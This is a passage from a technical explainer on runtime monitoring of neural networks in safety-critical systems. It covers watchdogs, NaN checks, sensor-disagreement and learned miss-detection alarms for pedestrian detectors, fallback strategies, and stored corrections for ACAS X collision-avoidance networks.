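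A built-in direction can also prevent some missing outputs. The wrapper in the first section passes on a reading only if it is 1.5 or more. If the network is monotone and its reading at x = 2 is at least 1.5, the wrapper will also pass on the reading at every higher x, so one check rules out missing reports for all more severe inputs. A constant network with an output of 1 would fail that check. Engineers can't do the same for a pedestrian detector that works from pixels, because a person can be brighter or darker than the background, so no pixel has a direction that always makes a pedestrian more likely.

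## Catching both failures while the system runs

While a car is driving, the rest of its software has to detect when output from the pedestrian detector is missing. This is easiest when the detector sends nothing by its deadline or sends something that ordinary software can recognise as invalid.

### Late, empty and stale outputs

A watchdog timer is a countdown, usually in separate hardware, that a program must keep restarting. If the detector has to deliver its boxes within 0.1 seconds, it restarts the countdown after each delivery. If the countdown reaches zero, the watchdog triggers a fallback, which is whatever the car does without the detector's output. A heartbeat is a message that a program sends at regular intervals even when it has nothing to report, so the receiver can tell an empty road from a stopped detector. As with the discharge letter, the receiver can also check each message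 for required fields, including an explicit count of pedestrians.

These checks can miss failures if they are put in the wrong place. If a separate routine restarts the watchdog, it will keep doing so while the network is stuck, and the watchdog won't detect the failure. If the camera freezes, the detector may keep processing the same picture and deliver well-formed boxes on time. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that software faults often produce missing, stale or empty frames, and recommends checks on timestamps and frame sequences. The timestamp should record when the camera took the picture, because the time of the message would look normal even if the picture were old.

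### When a score is not a number

A numerical fault can silence an alarm without stopping the program. Suppose a network gives "pedestrian" a raw score of 100 and "no pedestrian" a raw score of 98. The software converts these into a probability:

e¹⁰⁰ / (e¹⁰⁰ + e⁹⁸) ≈ 0.88

In the common 32-bit number format, the largest finite value is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Both e¹⁰⁰ and e⁹⁸ are larger than that, so the computer stores them as infinity. Infinity divided by infinity has no defined value, so the computer returns a special code called NaN, for "not a number".

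Under the standard rules of computer arithmetic, NaN is neither above nor below any threshold. A program that reports a pedestrian if the score is above 0.5 will therefore report nobody when the score is NaN, and it will continue without an error message. If the program instead reported a pedestrian unless the score was below 0.5, the same NaN would trigger a report.

The remedy is a finite-value test, which checks that the score is neither NaN nor infinite before the program compares it with anything. A score that fails the test counts as a missing output. The test should come immediately after the calculation, because later steps can hide the fault. For example, some versions of max(0, z) return 0 when z is NaN, so a ReLU that uses one would turn the NaN into an ordinary zero. Developers can also prevent this overflow by subtracting the larger score from both scores before exponentiating,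 which gives e⁰ / (e⁰ + e⁻²), again about 0.88.

Overflow accounted for 46.8% of the errors from unstable calculations that *DeepStability* (2022) catalogued in deep learning software. The study also found that Keras, a popular software library, kept training networks after their error had become NaN. Such faults are easier to overlook on GPUs, the graphics processors that run most large networks. Rathnasuriya, Majoju and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection*, explain that GPUs lack the flags that ordinary processors use to record an invalid operation, so developers have to add the checks themselves.

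A finite-value test catches only some numerical faults. Of the 397 GPU bugs that Rathnasuriya and colleagues examined, 12.1% involved special values such as NaN and infinity, while 45.1% showed up as wrong results. In one example, the same sum came to 799.969 on a CPU and 794.618 on a GPU, and both would pass the test because both are finite.

*Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions* (Sharmin, Zahid and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches for inputs that trigger numerical faults. It found 13 bugs in 15 real machine learning applications, including one where a program that should have found a tumour in a brain scan reported "no tumor". Another tool, described in *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Heuristic Guidance Based on Multiple Model Measurements* (2025), found 175 bugs that produced NaN or inconsistent results,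 but only 19 that caused a crash. Numerical faults are clearly common in the code, but it is less clear how often they occur in use, because both tools looked for inputs that would cause failures.

### Comparing sensors and successive pictures

To catch a missed pedestrian, software has to compare the detector's output with other evidence. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) describes short programs that do this. One raises an alarm if a lidar detector finds a vehicle where the camera detector finds none, and another if a vehicle disappears from a video and soon reappears. The researchers checked 50 random alarms of each kind and found a real error behind 98% of the sensor-disagreement alarms and 96% of the disappearance alarms.

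Those percentages don't tell us how many misses the checks overlooked. For sensor comparisons, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, provide the missing half. They ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on 187,544 labelled objects from nuScenes:

| Objects | Both found | One found | Neither found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8% | 31.0% | 31.2% |
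| Pedestrians | 28.4% | 34.5% | 37.1% |
| Within 10 m | 70.9% | 23.9% | 5.2% |
| Beyond 50 m | 19.1% | 22.6% | 58.3% |

A disagreement alarm can catch only the objects in the middle column. The camera detector missed 53.6% of all objects and the lidar detector 39.8%, so if their misses were independent, both would have missed about 21%. The real figure was 31.2%, because distant and half-hidden objects are hard for both. Cao and colleagues counted an object as missed unless a box overlapped it enough, so some of these objects did have a box, but in the wrong place. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that strong light can also make both sensors fail together, by overexposing the camera and saturating the lidar.

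The disappearance check has a different gap, since it only covers objects that the detector has already found. The version that Kang and colleagues tested also raises its alarm only after the object reappears, which is soon enough for improving the detector afterwards but too late for braking. A live version would have to respond to the disappearance itself, so it would also raise an alarm for every car that turns off the road.

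### Learned alarms for missed objects

Another option is to train a second network to recognise when the first has missed something. In *Did You Miss the Sign?*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019) noticed that when a detector misses a traffic sign, its inner layers often still respond strongly at the sign's position. Their alarm network uses these responses to identify missed signs. On Belgian test pictures, 89.9% of its alarms were correct at a setting that caught 80% of the misses. In simulated fog, 76.5% were correct.

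The 80% rate is calculated only from misses that left a strong response. If a quarter of all missed signs left no strong response, the alarm would catch 60% of all missed signs.

Newer results on harder tasks are less encouraging. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) trained an alarm for a lidar detector, covering road users up to 50 metres ahead. The alarm examines several frames in a row, which worked slightly better than examining one.

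| Frames with a miss that raise an alarm | Frames without a miss that raise an alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

About 15% of the test frames contained a miss. At the 80% setting, 1,000 frames would produce about 122 correct alarms and 425 false ones. The dataset has two labelled frames per second, so this is almost one false alarm every second. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend the alarm only as a supplement to other evidence. They also tried using the detector's own confidence as the alarm signal, but it did worse than guessing. This is probably because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, so some of their detections are very confident.

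For cameras, the alarm network in *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) failed to flag between 3% and 21% of the pictures with a missed object, depending on the detector and dataset. The 3% came from the test in which the network was worst at telling these pictures from the rest, so it probably also raised many false alarms there.

In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) compare the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network. A mismatch suggests that the detector has missed somebody, so the system rejects the picture. They set the mismatch limit to reject 5% of the pictures in which the detector had found everyone. Among the accepted pictures, the share of people found rose from 64.3% to 84.5%. In rain, snow and fog it rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. The comparison doesn't find the people the detector missed, so people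 in the rejected pictures depend entirely on the fallback.

### Watching for wrong-way moves

A monitor can catch a direction failure by storing each input and output and comparing them with the next pair. When x goes from 3 to 4, the output of the first section's network f falls from 3 to 2, and the monitor can raise an alarm, reject the new output or clip it to 3. If the network has only one input variable and always gives the same output for the same input, every such alarm is a real direction failure.

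The comparison is much weaker when the network has several inputs. Suppose an engine's cooling must never fall as its temperature T rises at a fixed speed, and the network correctly calculates T + 3S, where S is the speed in suitable units. If T rises by 2 while S falls by 1, the cooling correctly falls by 1. A monitor that looks only at T raises a false alarm, and clipping replaces the correct output with a wrong one. If the network has instead learned −T + 3S, its output wrongly falls as T rises at a fixed speed. But when T rises by 2 and S rises by 1, the cooling still rises by 1, so the monitor misses the fault.

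The monitor could check the output only when T alone has changed, but sensor noise shifts almost every input slightly at every reading, so this rarely happens. If every input has a required direction, the monitor can also check when all the changes should push the output the same way. With ten inputs that fluctuate independently, that happens about once in 512 readings. Some outputs are noisy too, and a tolerance wide enough to ignore this noise will also hide small reversals.

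Where time allows, it is better to run one of the direction tests described earlier on the current input, or to use the envelope.

A monitor can also look for outputs that swing back and forth. Kang and colleagues did this for a network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from electrical recordings of the heart. Medical guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal for this diagnosis, so the monitor raises an alarm if the classification changes and changes back within 30 seconds. All 50 alarms they checked flagged real errors, though the alarm doesn't show which classification was wrong.

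SCANN's bounds were fixed in advance, but Kurd and colleagues warn that imposing new bounds while a controller is running can make its output jump. If the output is 80 and the new upper limit is 60, the output drops by 20 at once, which could damage an engine. They suggest smoothing the transition, but the output then stays above the new limit until the transition is complete.

### Choosing a fallback

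When a check fails, the system has to act without the network's output, and any fallback it uses can replace a missing output with a wrong one.

| Fallback | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | A person walking at 1.5 m/s is 1.5 m from the stored position after one second |
| Use a safe default | "No pedestrian" hides people, and "pedestrian ahead" makes the car brake for nothing |
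| Switch to a simpler model | It may miss the same person, or give an answer that differs sharply from the last one |
| Hand over to a human | The driver may be looking away, or may need more time than is left |
| Shut down | A car that stops in a fast lane becomes an obstacle |

Reusing the last value is often the best choice for a very short gap. In a scenario in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracker keeps the vehicle in memory until the ninth missed detection in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. A longer memory would help here but would also make the car brake for vehicles that had already driven away. One sensible compromise is to hold the last value briefly while slowing down, and to stop if the detections don't return.

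The safe default depends on the situation. Stopping is usually safe for a train, but an aircraft in flight can't stop. The choice is easier for a credit model, because an application with no estimate can go to a person who has days to decide. Handing control to a driver is harder, because the driver has only seconds to respond and, after a few hours of false alarms, may no longer react to a real one.

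Whichever fallback engineers choose, the substitute output should carry its age and a label marking it as a substitute. Otherwise, the program that plans the car's path will treat a two-second-old position as a fresh measurement, and nobody will be able to see that an output was missing.

### Stored corrections for aircraft

If engineers know the right answer for every input, they can correct the network's mistakes in advance. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues did this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) for two simplified, open-source versions of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. HCAS tells pilots to turn, and VCAS tells them to climb or descend. In both, a large table gives the right advice for each point on a grid of situations, and the networks are compressed copies of that table.

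The researchers ran the networks at every grid point and stored the correct advice wherever a network got it wrong. In operation, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point and uses the stored correction if there is one. Otherwise it uses the network's advice.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
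| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the table at every grid point, no matter how badly the networks perform, because a worse network just needs more corrections. A decision takes less than 0.1 milliseconds on a desktop computer, and the real system needs only one per second.

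The memory saving is less convincing because Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB or more that a table for the real ACAS X would need, while HCAS and VCAS cover far fewer situations. A plain list with one byte of advice per grid point would take only about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than either safety net. The researchers estimate that more compact storage would shrink the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB, and they expect one for the real system to be considerably larger than those they built.

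The guarantee does not cover situations between grid points. HCAS has 41 values for the direction to the other aircraft, about 9 degrees apart on average, and the best advice may change within that gap. The original tables handled this by interpolating between neighbouring points. An earlier safety net, from 2021, used verifiers to cover whole regions instead of single points, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds and one value of the time to closest approach.

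A safety net also reproduces any mistake in the table, including advice that changes in the wrong direction. And it can't work without a table. Engineers can calculate the right advice for 36 million encounters between two aircraft, but they have no such table for the pictures a car's camera might take.
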